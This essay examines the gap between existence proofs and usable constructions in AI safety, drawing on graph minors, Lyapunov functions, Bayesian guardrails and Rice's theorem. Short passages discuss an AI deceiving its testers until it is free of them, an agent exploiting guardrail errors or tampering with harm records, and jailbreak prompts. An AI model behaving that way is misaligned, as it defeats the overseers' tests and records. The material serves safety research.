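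### What it would take to find the table

If its premises hold, the proof shows that an AI that does as well as a good human team is possible in principle. Despite its title, the proof is nearly constructive in the logician's sense. Claims of the form "some system is safe in every run" raise the excluded-middle problem when the number of runs is unlimited, but Roko's outcomes, inputs and tables are all finite in number. A constructive mathematician accepts that a finite list either contains an object with some property or doesn't, as long as there is a test for the property, because one can check every item. In principle, then, one could find the table by trying them all.

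The numbers rule this out. Suppose that the table receives inputs of only 1,000 bits, the length of a text message of 125 characters. It needs a row for each possible input, and there are

2^1000 ≈ 10^301

of them. The observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms, so each atom would have to store around 10^221 rows. If every row holds the history of ten such messages, the number of rows rises to 2^10,000, or about 10^3,010. A search would be far worse than storage. Even if each row contains just one bit of output, there are 2^(2^1000) different tables with 1,000-bit inputs.

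*implications of automated ontology identification*, a post about learning what a predictor's internal calculations mean, also considers a predictor that is just a giant lookup table, and notes that it wouldn't fit inside the universe. The post therefore requires some structure beyond correct answers, namely that the predictor also compute certain intermediate results.

The table is too big to build, but a machine with the same behaviour might not be. Human brains are small and already compute the advisers' behaviour. This is the best reason to believe in Roko's compact approximation, but it comes from biology and is not part of the proof. A funder who accepts only the proof learns that a suitable function exists, but has no more reason than before to expect anyone to find a machine that computes it.

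The search also needs a way to compare two tables. This requires predicting what the world would be like under each and determining which result is more desirable, and no program does either. If a program could calculate desirability as a score, a constructive mathematician could find a table whose score is within any chosen margin of the highest. Without a way to calculate it, even a computer with unlimited speed could not carry out the search.

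The board game Hex has the first of these problems without the second. Two players take turns placing stones on a diamond-shaped board of hexagonal cells, and each tries to connect one pair of opposite sides. The game always ends and can't end in a draw, so one player has a strategy that always wins. John Nash showed in the late 1940s that it can't be the second player. If it were, the first player could place a stone anywhere and then follow the second player's strategy, ignoring the extra stone. If the strategy called for the cell that stone occupies, the first player would place another stone anywhere. An extra stone never hurts in Hex, so the first player would win too, which is impossible because only one player can win.

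The proof doesn't identify any good move, including the first. It has the first player place a stone anywhere, but only to refute the idea that the second player can force a win, and some opening moves lose against perfect play. Computers have found winning strategies for small boards, but nobody knows one for large boards. An 11 × 11 board has 121 cells, each of which is empty or holds one of two colours, so there are up to 3^121 positions, or about 5 × 10^57. Still, anyone can see who won a finished game by looking at the board, so it is clear what a search should look for.

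Hex players have also acted on the theorem alone. A player who is offered the choice should go first. To make the game fairer, many people let the second player decide whether to swap sides after the first stone is placed. Players can see why this rule helps without knowing the winning strategy.

### A constructive version, and the danger of searching for the best

Roger Dearnaley replied to Roko's proof with what he called a quick sketch of a constructive version. In outline, it goes like this:

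- Build a superintelligence that models people and the world very accurately and keeps track of its own uncertainty.
- Have it predict how desirable a representative sample of people would say a possible state of the world is. It should give less weight to people who are drunk, ill or otherwise poor judges, and correct for how they would change their minds after learning more.
- Combine these opinions with a fair averaging method, add up the result over everyone alive in that state, and total it over time.
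- Estimate the error in each score and lower the score accordingly, by enough to allow for the number of states compared.
- Pick the state with the highest remaining score and the most reliable plan for reaching it. Repeat as the system learns, keeping options open along the way.

Roko had just argued that a best outcome exists without saying how to find it, but he objected to the search in the last step. Someone who needs a childminder can safely choose the best of 20 local candidates by some measure of quality and cost. Choosing the best of all possible arrangements of matter in a two-metre cube is riskier, because the winner may be bad in ways that nobody understands. *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* illustrates the same worry with the Outcome Pump, an imaginary device that resets time until a specified outcome occurs. Someone who uses it to get their mother out of a burning building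 may find that an explosion has thrown her out.

Dearnaley answered that the penalty for uncertainty grows with the size of the search. Choosing among 20 childminders takes log2(20) ≈ 4.3 bits of selection. Choosing among arrangements of matter in the box takes many times Avogadro's number (about 6 × 10^23) of bits, so the system has to stay much closer to what it knows well.

A standard result in statistics shows how large the penalty would be. Suppose that N options are equally good and that each estimate of their quality has an independent error that follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The highest estimate then exceeds the true value by at most

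σ × √(2 ln N)

on average. For 20 childminders, this is about 2.4σ. For a search of 6 × 10^23 bits, N is 2 to that power, and the bound is about 9 × 10^11 σ, or nearly a trillion standard deviations. A penalty that large rejects every option about which there is any noticeable doubt, which is what Dearnaley intends. But the calculation relies on the errors following the assumed distribution out to a trillion standard deviations, and nobody could check that. If extreme errors are more common than the normal distribution implies, the penalty is too small in exactly the cases it exists for.

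Roko accepted that the reply was a fair point but still doubted it would work in practice. He preferred to start with human childminders and screen them with interviews and drug tests. Dearnaley referred readers to a longer post for the details of his outline. As it stands, the outline is constructive only in form, because its first step is to build a superintelligence that can be trusted to carry out the rest.

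### Two controllers and an open conjecture

A proof that doesn't identify the safe system is much more useful if there are few candidates and their code is available. Suppose again that a team has proved controller A safe if Goldbach's conjecture is true and controller B safe if it is false. The team can't tell which one to install, but it may be able to use both.

Controllers A and B each act as a filter, listing the actions they permit at every step. "A is safe" here means that no sequence of actions permitted by A leads to a forbidden state. The team adds a supervisor that allows an action only if it is on both lists. Refusing to act is assumed to be always safe, meaning that both lists include "do nothing" in every state.

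Suppose the supervisor let the system reach a forbidden state. A permitted every action that led there, so A is not safe and the conjecture can't be true. B also permitted every action, so B is not safe and the conjecture can't be false. This is a contradiction, so the supervisor never lets the system reach a forbidden state. The proof is constructive even though the team still doesn't know which controller is safe, and the team can install the supervisor today.

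The supervisor makes the system less useful. Suppose the controllers set a chemical pump to a whole number of litres per minute, where 0 means refusing. In one state, A permits 0 to 5 and B permits 0 and 4 to 8, so the supervisor allows 0, 4 and 5. In another, A permits 0 to 3 and B permits 0 and 6 to 8, so the supervisor allows only 0 and the pump stops, although one of the two controllers could have kept it running safely.

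Adding more candidates quickly reduces the number of actions the method permits. If each candidate independently permits 60% of the possible actions, two candidates both permit 36% of them, and ten all permit 0.6%. The method would permit only refusal if it were applied to all of Roko's possible tables. Bayesian proposals that bound risk by using several hypotheses face a similar trade-off between caution and usefulness.

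The method fails if refusing is dangerous. An aircraft can't stop, so for a collision-avoidance system, "do nothing" means flying straight on. If another aircraft is approaching head-on, A may permit only a left turn and B only a right turn. The supervisor then has no action to allow, and the default leads to a crash. *Reachable set*, a section of a textbook on motion planning, defines the states that a vehicle can reach without hitting an obstacle, assuming it can stop before its momentum makes a collision inevitable. Without that assumption, the set of safe motions is smaller.

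Sometimes the supervisor can avoid the trap by acting earlier. If both controllers permit a left turn while the other aircraft is still far away, the supervisor should turn left then. To find out whether this is always possible in a model with finitely many states, the team marks every state in which the two lists have no action in common. It then marks every state in which each shared action could lead to a marked state, repeating this until no new marks appear. If the starting state is unmarked, the supervisor can keep the system in unmarked states forever. Eclipse's *Reachability, deadlock, blocking and livelock* teaches the related problems of deadlock and blocking as basic concepts for engineers who generate supervisors automatically.

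If the starting state is marked, the team must either leave the aircraft on the ground or bet on one controller. A is the obvious choice, because mathematicians have confirmed Goldbach's conjecture for every even number up to 4 × 10^18 and most of them believe it. But the team would then be relying on its confidence in the conjecture, and the existence proof would no longer guarantee that the installed system is safe.

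### Building an aligned AI out of imitations of people

In a later post, *Turing-Test-Passing AI implies Aligned AI*, Roko replaced the lookup table with something closer to a method. A machine passes the ordinary Turing test if a person conversing with it can't tell it from a human. Roko's strong form says that for any human H there is a machine m(H) whose outputs no detector can statistically distinguish from those of H. The detector may combine people and machines but may use at most 10^30 arithmetic operations in total. It compares many copies of H with many copies of m(H) over, say, a year, in various everyday conditions, such as being sleepy, surprised or slightly drunk.

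Defining alignment by comparison with people is an older idea. *Value Alignment, Fair Play, and the Rights of Service Robots* (2018) describes earlier proposals for a Moral Turing Test, which treat value alignment as a special case of behaving indistinguishably from a human.

Roko gives two definitions of an aligned AI. Under the weaker one, the AI makes each outcome as likely as it would be under continued human government. Under the stronger one, it scores as well on a chosen measure U as the best possible team of up to 10 billion people with roughly Earth's present resources.

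The recipe for the weaker definition is to imagine replacing people with their imitations one at a time, starting with those in charge, such as the president of the United States. If a replacement detectably changed the course of the world, the rest of the world would have distinguished the machine from the person, and the machine would have failed the strong Turing test. The machine passes by assumption, so the replacement makes no detectable difference, and the same reasoning applies to the next one until machines hold every position of control. The argument for the stronger definition is the same, except that it begins with the best possible team. Nobody would have to lose a job, because the machines could receive the same information as officials, and robotic police and soldiers could carry out the machines' orders.

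Unlike the lookup-table proof, this argument describes how to assemble the larger system, given a way to make m(H) from H. It assumes rather than proves that machines like m(H) exist. Roko defends this assumption on the grounds that the brain computes some function, which another device could also compute. One commenter put the chance of an AI ever passing such a strict test below 1%, at least without a superintelligence to help build it.

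The limit on the detector is also a problem, because in the proof the detector is the rest of the world. A common but very uncertain estimate is that a human brain does the equivalent of 10^15 operations per second. At that rate, 8 billion people use up 10^30 operations in about a day and a half. After that, the assumption no longer rules out a detectable difference. Roko has also stated the recipe with a limit of 10^35, which would last about 400 years. He acknowledges that a detector the size of the world is overkill and expects a local one around each person to work nearly as well, though the proof would be less clean.

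Small differences can also add up. If each replacement changes the probability of any outcome by at most ε, n replacements can change it by as much as nε. To keep the total change below 1% after 8 billion replacements, ε must be no more than about 10^-12, and detecting a difference that small takes on the order of 10^24 samples. A commenter made a similar point with a pile of sand that seems stable as each grain is added, until it collapses. Roko replied that if each machine has the same distribution of behaviour as the person it copies, the group of machines has the same distribution as the group of people. That is correct for exact copies, but the strong Turing test guarantees only that a limited detector can't find the difference.

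The commenter jimrandomh objected that an AI that knows it is being tested could deceive its testers by imitating a human until it no longer has to. Roko answered that such an AI doesn't pass, because passing means acting as the human would in all circumstances, whether or not anyone is watching. He compared this property to a building's centre of mass, which exists even if nobody has measured it. jimrandomh then asked what use the test was. Roko's definition preserves the theorem, but it also means no test before deployment can establish the theorem's main assumption.

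Even exact imitations would inherit human failings. Another commenter listed dictatorship, corruption and aggression as ways human organisations are misaligned. Roko replied that matching the outcome we would get without AI is already more than other proposals offer. Under the weaker definition, though, an AI counts as aligned even if it reproduces a war that people would have started. The stronger definition avoids this only if someone can specify U and identify the best possible team, whose members, according to Roko, need not currently exist.

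jimrandomh suggested restating the post as a conditional: if people can build a machine that makes imitations of humans, most of the technical problem of alignment goes away. They would still have to solve the usual problems of human politics and stop anyone else from building a superintelligence of another kind. Roko thinks that making the imitations is by far the easiest of these tasks, and that developers could do it by training a smaller model on data from a slightly superhuman one. He also expects the smallest model that imitates a person to have no room for a hidden plan of its own. He offers no proof of that, and by his own account a faithful copy would betray its users as often as the original would.

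## What lies between an existence proof and a usable construction

Roko's lookup-table proof is nearly constructive, but no physical computer could finish the search for the table. Whether a proof is constructive therefore settles only part of what an engineer needs to know. Someone who has proved that a suitable object exists may have any of the following:

- a proof with no method for finding the object
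- a method that must find it eventually, with no limit on how long that takes
- a method with a time limit that contains an unknown constant
- a method with a known time limit that is far too long
- a method that finishes in a time people can afford

Only a usable construction gives a developer something to deploy. An existence proof, or a result that falls between the two, can still affect decisions about what to research and how long to keep trying.

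### Fast algorithms that nobody can write down

A graph consists of points (vertices) and lines that join pairs of them (edges). Its minors are the graphs made by deleting its vertices and edges and by merging the two ends of an edge. Some properties pass from a graph to all its minors. For example, if a graph can be drawn on paper without crossing lines, so can all its minors. Such a drawing is possible exactly when the graph has neither of two minors: five vertices all joined to each other, or two groups of three vertices with every vertex in one group joined to every vertex in the other.

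Neil Robertson and Paul Seymour proved, in a series of papers that ended in 2004, that every property of this kind has a finite list of obstructions, the minimal graphs that lack the property. They also found a polynomial-time method for checking whether a given graph contains a fixed graph as a minor. Polynomial time means the number of steps is at most proportional to some fixed power of the input's size, which is the formal criterion of feasibility in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory*. Checking a graph against every obstruction therefore decides the property in polynomial time. *Nonconstructive Tools for Proving Polynomial-Time Decidability* (Fellows and Langston, 1988) used such tools to prove that several problems have fast algorithms, without producing the algorithms.

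Some graphs, but not all, can be arranged in space so that no closed loop of edges forms a knot, and this property passes to minors. A finite list of obstructions to such arrangements exists, so a polynomial-time test exists too, but nobody has the whole list. Mathematicians knew 264 obstructions in 2017. *Three Thousand Obstructions to Knotless Embedding* (Mattman and Pavelescu, 2026) lists 3,028, with between 7 and 19 vertices. This list is complete for graphs with up to 10 vertices or up to 23 edges, but nobody has a bound on the length of the full list.

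The partial list already provides a sound but incomplete test. If a graph has a listed obstruction as a minor, every arrangement of the graph contains a knot; otherwise, the test is inconclusive. Mattman and Pavelescu are confident that every graph on the list has this property, but for many entries, their evidence that the graph is minimal assumes a positive answer to an open question. If the answer is negative, some entries may be redundant, but the test would still be sound.

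*An Algorithm for Detecting Intrinsically Knotted Graphs* (2011) describes a slower test that works without a list. The program recognises some, and possibly all, of the graphs that always contain a knot, but it first has to find every closed loop, and the number of loops can grow exponentially with the number of edges. Mathematicians do know the full list for the related question of whether a graph can avoid having two linked loops. *A Brief Survey on Intrinsically Knotted and Linked Graphs* (2020) points out that anyone can write down that test, because the list has only seven graphs.

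No general method can compute such lists. For any program e, consider the property "e is still running after as many steps as the graph has vertices". Running e for that many steps tests whether a graph has the property, and the property passes to minors because a minor never has more vertices than the original graph. If e never finishes, every graph has the property and the list of obstructions is empty; otherwise, the list isn't empty. A method that turned such tests into lists would therefore determine whether any given program finishes, which is impossible. Fellows and Langston made this observation, according to *Algorithmic Meta-Theorems* (2009), and later proved with Bruno Courcelle that a definition of the property in a standard logical language isn't enough to compute the list either.

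For particular properties, people have improved on a bare existence proof. The genus of a graph is the number of handles a surface needs for the graph to be drawn on it without crossings. Robertson and Seymour's theorem implies that for each k some fast algorithm tests whether the genus is at most k, but it doesn't supply one. Downey, in *The Birth and Early Years of Parameterized Complexity*, recalls that Fellows and Langston had a single algorithm for all k, and that Bojan Mohar's 1999 work added a time limit computable from k.

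An algorithm can do without the full list if it checks its own answers. It starts with the obstructions found so far. If the graph contains one of them, the answer is no. Otherwise, the algorithm treats its list as complete and uses it to build a drawing step by step. A finished drawing proves that the answer is yes. If the construction fails, the list must be incomplete, so the algorithm searches for another obstruction and tries again. It has to extend the list only finitely many times, and the computation this takes doesn't depend on the graph. Every answer is reliable, including the first, but the user may have no idea how long the first will take.

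### Searching through all programs

The same kind of checking could help find a safe controller. Suppose someone proves that there is a controller that can be proved safe in some formal system. A program can then check every pair of a controller and a proof file, shortest first, and must eventually find a safe controller. The theorem doesn't limit how long this takes, but the search is possible because a computer can check a proof file in finite time. Without the proof files, the program would have to confirm that each candidate is safe in every run.

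Leonid Levin's universal search, from 1973, adds a time limit. It runs all programs in parallel and checks whatever they output. As Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, explains, a program of length l bits gets a fraction 2^−l of the computing time. If some program of that length finds a solution and the check confirms it after T steps in all, the search needs at most

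2^l × T

steps. Nobody has to know the program beforehand. But suppose that it is 100 bits long, about as long as 12 characters of text, and takes one microsecond. The limit is then about 1.3 × 10^30 microseconds, or 40 million billion years.

Hutter's algorithm reduces the multiplying factor to 5. It searches all proofs for ones that show that some program solves the problem within some time limit, and spends 80% of its time running the program with the best proven limit so far. Nobody knows whether a computer can multiply two n × n tables of numbers in about n² log n steps. If some program provably can, Hutter's algorithm takes at most about five times as long as that program on large enough tables. But it also adds a constant of at least 40 × 2^(L+1) steps, where L is the length in bits of the proof about that program. For a 1,000-bit proof, the length of a short paragraph, the constant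 is almost 10^303 steps.

Hutter calls these constants "tremendous", but notes that people have used Levin's search successfully when they applied it with care. One way to speed up the search is to stop allocating time by program length alone. If a code-writing AI model proposes a suitable controller once in 1,000 attempts, a developer needs about 1,000 attempts on average, however long the controller's code is. The checker still rejects unsuitable controllers, so the developer doesn't have to trust the model. Both approaches require a precise definition of what counts as a solution.

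### Lyapunov functions

Control engineers often face this situation. Their standard certificate for showing that a system returns to a resting state after a disturbance is a Lyapunov function, a method Aleksandr Lyapunov introduced in 1892. The function assigns each state a number V that is zero at the resting state, positive everywhere else, and decreasing as the system moves.

The simplest example is a quantity x that shrinks at a rate equal to its own size:

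dx/dt = −x.

Take V = x². By the chain rule,

dV/dt = 2x · dx/dt = −2x²,

which is negative unless x = 0. So V keeps falling and x approaches 0. The function also provides a safety guarantee. If the system starts with V ≤ 4, V can never rise above 4, so x always stays between −2 and 2. The engineer has covered every run without calculating any of them.

Converse Lyapunov theorems go in the other direction. Under mild conditions, any system that reliably returns to its resting state has a Lyapunov function. For systems that return fast enough, a typical proof defines V(x) as the total of the squared distance from rest over the whole future of a run that starts at x. In the example, the run is x·e^−t, so

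V(x) = ∫₀^∞ x² e^(−2t) dt = x²/2,

which works. But the formula was available only because the equation is easy to solve. For most systems of practical interest, nobody has a formula for the runs, and an engineer who did would hardly need V.

Engineers therefore guess V and have a solver check the guess. Consider this invented system:

dx/dt = −x + 4y, dy/dt = −y.

The first guess is V = x² + y². Its rate of change is −2x² + 8xy − 2y², and the solver finds that at x = 1, y = 1 the rate is +4, so the guess fails. The counterexample suggests giving y more weight. With V = x² + 4y², the rate is −2(x − 2y)², which is zero at x = 2, y = 1, so this guess fails too. With V = x² + 5y², the rate is

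−2[(x − 2y)² + y²],

which is negative everywhere except at rest. The system is stable, and anyone can check the algebra.

In *Neural Lyapunov Control* (2019), Ya-Chien Chang, Nima Roohi and Sicun Gao automated this loop with a neural network as V. Training adjusts the network to fit the conditions at sampled states, a solver searches for states where they fail, and those states are added to the next round of training. A solver that works to a numerical tolerance usually has to exclude a small region around the resting state, where V and its rate of change are both close to zero. The guarantee rests on the solver's check, so it doesn't matter how training produced V.

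The loop can fail even for a stable system, because the converse theorem doesn't promise a V of the kind the engineer is searching for. Amir Ali Ahmadi, Miroslav Krstic and Pablo Parrilo proved in 2011 that the system

dx/dt = −x + xy, dy/dt = −y

always returns to rest but has no polynomial Lyapunov function. A run that starts at x = 1, y = 20 reaches an x of about 9 million before it turns back, and larger starting values of y make this peak grow exponentially. V has to be higher at the start than at the peak, and polynomials grow too slowly for that. A search through polynomials of every degree would never succeed, although V = ln(1 + x²) + y² works.

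### Networks that are easy to certify

The looseness of a neural network's interval bounds depends on both the function and how the network computes it. For x between 0 and 1, ReLU(x) and ReLU(2x) − ReLU(x) both equal x. The interval bounds are 0 and 1 for the first, which is exact, and −1 and 2 for the second.

*Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (Baader, Mirman and Vechev, 2019) proves that for every continuous function on a closed, bounded region and every tolerance, some ReLU network approximates the function within that tolerance and has interval bounds that are just as close to the function's true range on every box of inputs. So a developer who gets loose bounds from one network can't conclude that interval bounds are too crude for the function, because another network approximating the same function might have tighter bounds.

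The theorem doesn't show that that network would be small enough to build. One natural way to build such networks is to lay a grid over the inputs and give each cell its own group of units. If the inputs have 3,072 pixel values and the grid divides the range of each into only two parts, it has 2^3072, or about 10^925, cells. The theorem also doesn't show that training on examples would find a suitable network of any size. Developers could therefore continue to lose accuracy when they train for verification, even though accurate, certifiable networks exist.

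*The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) later showed that for any network that classifies just three points, there is a valid specification about those points that interval bounds can't prove. This is consistent with the earlier theorem, where the network is chosen to suit a function and tolerance that are already fixed, because the later result starts with a fixed network. Developers can take the two results as a reason to settle the specification before training, since no single network will let interval bounds prove every valid specification someone might think of afterwards.

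### Bounds from a Bayesian predictor

Some safety bounds contain an unknown quantity even after an engineer has built the system. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) study a guardrail that rejects an AI agent's proposed action if the risk of harm is too high. The guardrail assigns a prior probability to each theory in a list of theories about the world, and updates it to a posterior probability as data come in. Each theory also gives a probability that the action causes harm. Bengio and colleagues assume that one of the theories is true, but nobody knows which.

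An invented example with three theories shows how the paper's two main bounds work.

| Theory | Posterior probability | Probability of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.018 |
| Moderate | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.009 |
| Pessimistic | 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.008 |

One bound applies if the observations are independent draws from the same distribution. The guardrail picks the theory with the largest product and uses that theory's probability of harm as its risk estimate. Bengio and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, there is a number N such that after N observations this estimate is never below the true risk. In the table, the optimistic theory has the largest product, so the estimate is 2%. If the pessimistic theory is true, the real risk is 80%, which is consistent with the theorem because fewer than N observations have been made.

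The operator cannot tell when they have made the N observations that the guarantee requires. The paper notes that one can estimate the speed of learning under further assumptions, but the wait can be long. Suppose two theories put the risk per step at 0.1% and 0.2% and otherwise agree. The higher figure is true, but that theory started out 1,000 times less probable. On average, it needs about 18,000 observations to draw level, during which about 36 harmful events occur. Knowing that N exists is a reason to collect data in a safe setting, but not to approve a particular action today.

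The other bound holds from the first step and doesn't need independent observations. The guardrail shortlists every theory whose posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of itself and all the more probable theories. The bound is the highest probability of harm that any shortlisted theory gives. With α = 0.005, all three theories in the table qualify and the bound is 80%. With α = 0.05, the pessimistic theory is excluded and the bound is 10%.

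If the true theory has prior probability w and α < δw, it stays on the shortlist at every step with probability at least 1 − δ. When the three theories start out equally probable, w is 1/3, so α = 0.005 gives a confidence of about 98.5% and α = 0.05 gives about 85%. The operator doesn't need to know which theory is true to calculate this, because w is the same for all three.

With unequal priors, the operator can use the smallest one on the list. That fails for an infinite list, because the priors get arbitrarily close to zero and no single α covers every theory. If a theory's prior halves with each bit of its description, a true theory of 1,000 bits has w ≈ 10^−301. An α small enough to cover that theory would shortlist almost every theory the data hadn't ruled out. If the true theory isn't on the list at all, w is zero and the bound gives no protection.

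Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a game with ten possible actions and up to 25 steps. The agent earns rewards, but a reward above a threshold causes an explosion. The list has 1,024 equally probable theories, so 95% confidence requires α to be below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005. Over 10,000 episodes per setting, guardrails with a very small α prevented most explosions by rejecting almost every action, so the agent earned little. With α close to 1, the guardrail rarely rejected anything and explosions were common.

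An operator could use the shortlist bound today for a small problem with a finite list of theories. For larger problems, Bengio and colleagues leave open how to compute the posteriors, how to find the most cautious theory quickly and how to allow for errors if a neural network estimates the probabilities. An agent might learn to exploit those errors. The data on harm can also mislead, because the theories "harm has occurred" and "harm has been recorded" predict the same observations until the recording fails. The guardrail therefore has to keep both on the shortlist and treat tampering with the records as a harm.

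### Attacks that exist but nobody knows

Cryptographers have the opposite problem, because they can prove that an attack exists. A hash function turns a string of any length into a string of n bits, which people use as a fingerprint for files and messages. It should be hard to find a collision, two different strings with the same fingerprint. But there are 2^(n+1) − 1 strings of at most n bits and only 2^n fingerprints, so collisions exist. A short program that prints one therefore also exists, and it runs almost instantly.

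"No efficient program finds a collision" is false for every hash function. Rogaway (2007), in *Formalizing Human Ignorance*, points out that people mean nobody *knows* such a program, which is hard to express in mathematics. *A footnote on collision-resistance* gives the same reading of the claim that the hash function SHA-512 is collision-resistant. In theoretical work, cryptographers usually avoid the difficulty by drawing a hash function at random from a large family. Rogaway objects that nobody drew SHA-1, then a widely used hash function, at random from any family.

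His solution is to change the theorems. Digital signatures are an example. To sign a long message, a program usually hashes it and signs the fingerprint. The traditional theorem would be that if an efficient forger exists, an efficient collision-finder exists. This is worthless for a fixed hash function, because the collision-finder exists anyway. Rogaway's version includes an explicit procedure that turns a forger into an attack on one of the components:

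- Let the forger request signatures on messages of its choice and then produce a valid signature on a new message.
- If the new message has the same fingerprint as one of the earlier ones, output the two messages. They are a collision.
- Otherwise, output the new fingerprint with its signature. That is a forgery against the underlying scheme for signing short strings.

Anyone who can forge signatures can therefore find collisions or break the underlying scheme. If experts have tried hard to do both and failed, a bank has a reason to rely on the signatures. This supports the strong thesis, since only the constructive form of the theorem gives the bank that reason. The bank is also right to ignore the proof that a collision-finder exists. In 2017, researchers from Google and the Dutch institute CWI published a collision for SHA-1. The program that prints it had always existed in the mathematical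 sense, but users faced an attack that anyone could copy only once the collision was published.

If even one prompt makes a language model give a forbidden answer, a developer who claims that no efficient attacker can succeed is wrong, because a very short program that prints that prompt is an efficient attacker. This is true even if nobody has found the prompt. The developer could instead prove that no such prompt exists, or give an explicit procedure that turns any successful attack into a solution to a problem that experts have failed to solve.

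### Getting bounds and programs out of proofs

A proof that seems to show only that something exists sometimes contains more information than its author used. In the 1950s, Kreisel proposed analyzing classical proofs to recover this information. Ulrich Kohlenbach has developed this idea since the 1990s under the name proof mining, using a translation of Gödel's that records how each object in a proof depends on the others. He and his colleagues have extracted explicit bounds from many proofs, including some about the convergence of iterative algorithms.

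Suppose a system's failure rate never rises from one update to the next. Since it can't fall below 0, there must be an update after which it falls by no more than 0.1 in total. In general, nobody can compute which update that is, because a rate that has been steady for a million updates may still drop later. In 1949, Ernst Specker constructed a computable sequence of this kind for which no program can calculate how long to wait.

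A weaker statement has an explicit bound. Suppose the first 1,000 updates are divided into ten blocks of 100. If the rate fell by more than 0.1 in every block, it would fall by more than 1 in total, which is impossible because it starts at 1 or less and cannot be negative. So the rate falls by at most 0.1 in at least one block. An engineer who needs 100 steady updates for a comparison therefore knows that 1,000 updates are enough, but has to measure the rate to find out which block to use. Proof miners often replace "stable forever after some unknown time" with a bound of this kind. Likewise, an operator of the guardrail with an unknown N would gain more from knowing the maximum wait for a steady period of some chosen length than from knowing that N exists.

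Bounds extracted from a proof can be useless if the proof relies on very strong principles. Harvey Friedman, Robertson and Seymour showed that even a restricted version of the graph minor theorem cannot be proved in a theory far stronger than arithmetic, as *k-apices of minor-closed graph classes. I. Bounding the obstructions* (2021) explains. Proof mining cannot produce a general method for computing the obstructions of minor-closed graph classes, because the undecidability of the halting problem rules one out.

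Program extraction recovers code from a proof, rather than bounds. It works most directly on constructive proofs, and proof assistants such as Rocq (formerly Coq) can do it automatically. Xavier Leroy and his colleagues wrote most of CompCert, a verified C compiler, in Coq, proved it correct there, and extracted runnable code from it.

Extraction turns a proof that every permitted tank level has a safe inlet setting into a controller by removing the arithmetic that justifies each case. But if the proof gives "shut" as the safe setting at every level, the controller never opens the valve.

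## Impossibility theorems and what they leave open

An engineer who extracts a controller from a proof already has a proof that it is safe. If the controller came from a programmer or from training, someone still has to determine whether it is safe. Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951 that no single program can do this for every system. Several recent papers apply his theorem and related results to AI, and some conclude that verifiably safe general AI is impossible.

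### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem is about semantic properties, which depend only on what a program does and not on how its code is written. Never issuing a forbidden command is a semantic property, whereas having fewer than 100 lines is a property of the code itself and can be checked by counting. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. The theorem states that every non-trivial semantic property is undecidable, meaning that no program can take the code of an arbitrary program and always determine correctly whether that program has the property.

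The proof turns a verifier into a solution to the halting problem. Suppose that a program V could always tell whether a given program ever issues a forbidden command. To find out whether some program e finishes, write a new program with two steps:

1. Simulate e, without carrying out any commands it issues.
2. Issue a forbidden command.

The new program reaches step 2 only if e finishes, so V's verdict on it would show whether e finishes. Turing proved that no program can determine this for every e, so V can't exist. For other semantic properties, the proof replaces the forbidden command with some other behaviour that changes the verdict.

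In symbols, with c for a program, the theorem denies

∃V ∀c (V gives the right verdict on c).

The impossibility result doesn't rule out a proof of safety for a particular program c. The tank controller, for example, has a proof with only two cases. For any single program, some procedure trivially gives the right verdict, because either the program that prints "safe" or the program that prints "unsafe" is correct. The difficulty is knowing which one, as with the two controllers and Goldbach's conjecture.

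The theorem also allows verifiers that are sound but incomplete, such as one that searches for a proof and approves a program only when it finds one. Whichever sound formal system it uses, it will fail to approve some safe programs. Running a program on all inputs in parallel eventually exposes any forbidden command, so if every safe program had a proof, running this test alongside the proof search would always determine whether a program is safe. This is impossible because the property is undecidable. An engineer who designs a controller around a proof never has to deal with the safe programs that lack one.

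### Building systems from proven parts

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, assume that someone has written a judge, a program J(i, o) that decides whether the output o is acceptable for the input i. A model M is aligned if J approves M(i) for every i. By Rice's theorem, no program can determine for every model whether it is aligned. They recommend that AI developers instead build models whose architecture guarantees alignment.

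They also give a direct argument. For any supposed verifier, one can write a model that runs the verifier on the model's own code, then does the opposite of the verdict. If the verdict is "aligned", the model gives an output that J rejects. If it is "misaligned", the model gives only outputs that J approves. If the verifier never answers, it has also failed. This impossibility proof is constructive, since anyone with the code of a supposedly perfect verifier can write a program on which it fails.

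The positive half of the paper starts with a finite list of base models proved to have the desired property and operations proved to preserve it. Any system built from these models by applying the operations finitely many times therefore also has the property. These systems are enumerable, meaning that a program can list them one after another without end.

Running two programs in sequence preserves halting, because if each program always finishes, so does the sequence. It may not preserve approval by J. Suppose J approves an output exactly when it differs from the input by at most 1. J then approves the operation "add 1" but rejects the result of applying it twice, which adds 2. In general, J may approve f(i) as a response to i, and g(f(i)) as a response to f(i), but reject g(f(i)) as a response to i.

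An invariant is a condition that remains true after every operation if it was true before, so composing the operations preserves it too. "The tank holds at most 10 litres" is an invariant of the tank controller, so if it is true at the start, it remains true after any number of steps. The engineer therefore has to find an invariant that implies the specification, which can be as hard as finding a Lyapunov function. A neural network consists of additions, multiplications and activation functions. These operations preserve halting but not J's approval, so building a network from them doesn't make it aligned.

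Being able to list the aligned systems also helps less than it seems to, because the listing, like the search through pairs of controllers and proof files, may not produce anything useful in a practical amount of time.

Melo and colleagues have a more practical construction, which runs the model, submits its output to J, and returns a fallback output that J approves if J rejects the original. The combined system is aligned with respect to J, however the model was trained, as long as the model and J both halt. This requires an approved fallback for every input. Because J is a program, trying outputs in turn will find a fallback if one exists, but the search could take too long to be useful.

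The guarantee covers only what J specifies. In the paper's example, a classifier returns its confidence that an image shows a cat, and a last step forces the number to be between 0 and 1. The result is always a valid probability, but it may be high even when the image shows a dog. The paper acknowledges that defining J is the main difficulty in practice.

A language model may never produce the marker that ends its text, so developers cap the number of steps. An agent calls the model repeatedly in an outer loop, which may not end either, and a judge that evaluates single outputs doesn't cover the whole run. Melo and colleagues propose forced halting, for example with a counter that moves the agent to a final state after a fixed number of steps.

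With such a limit and inputs of L bits, one can check all 2^L inputs, so alignment becomes decidable. They suggest limiting the check to around 2^80 steps, which would take two weeks on a computer that performs 10^18 steps per second. But even at one step per input, that covers only 80-bit inputs, or ten characters of text.

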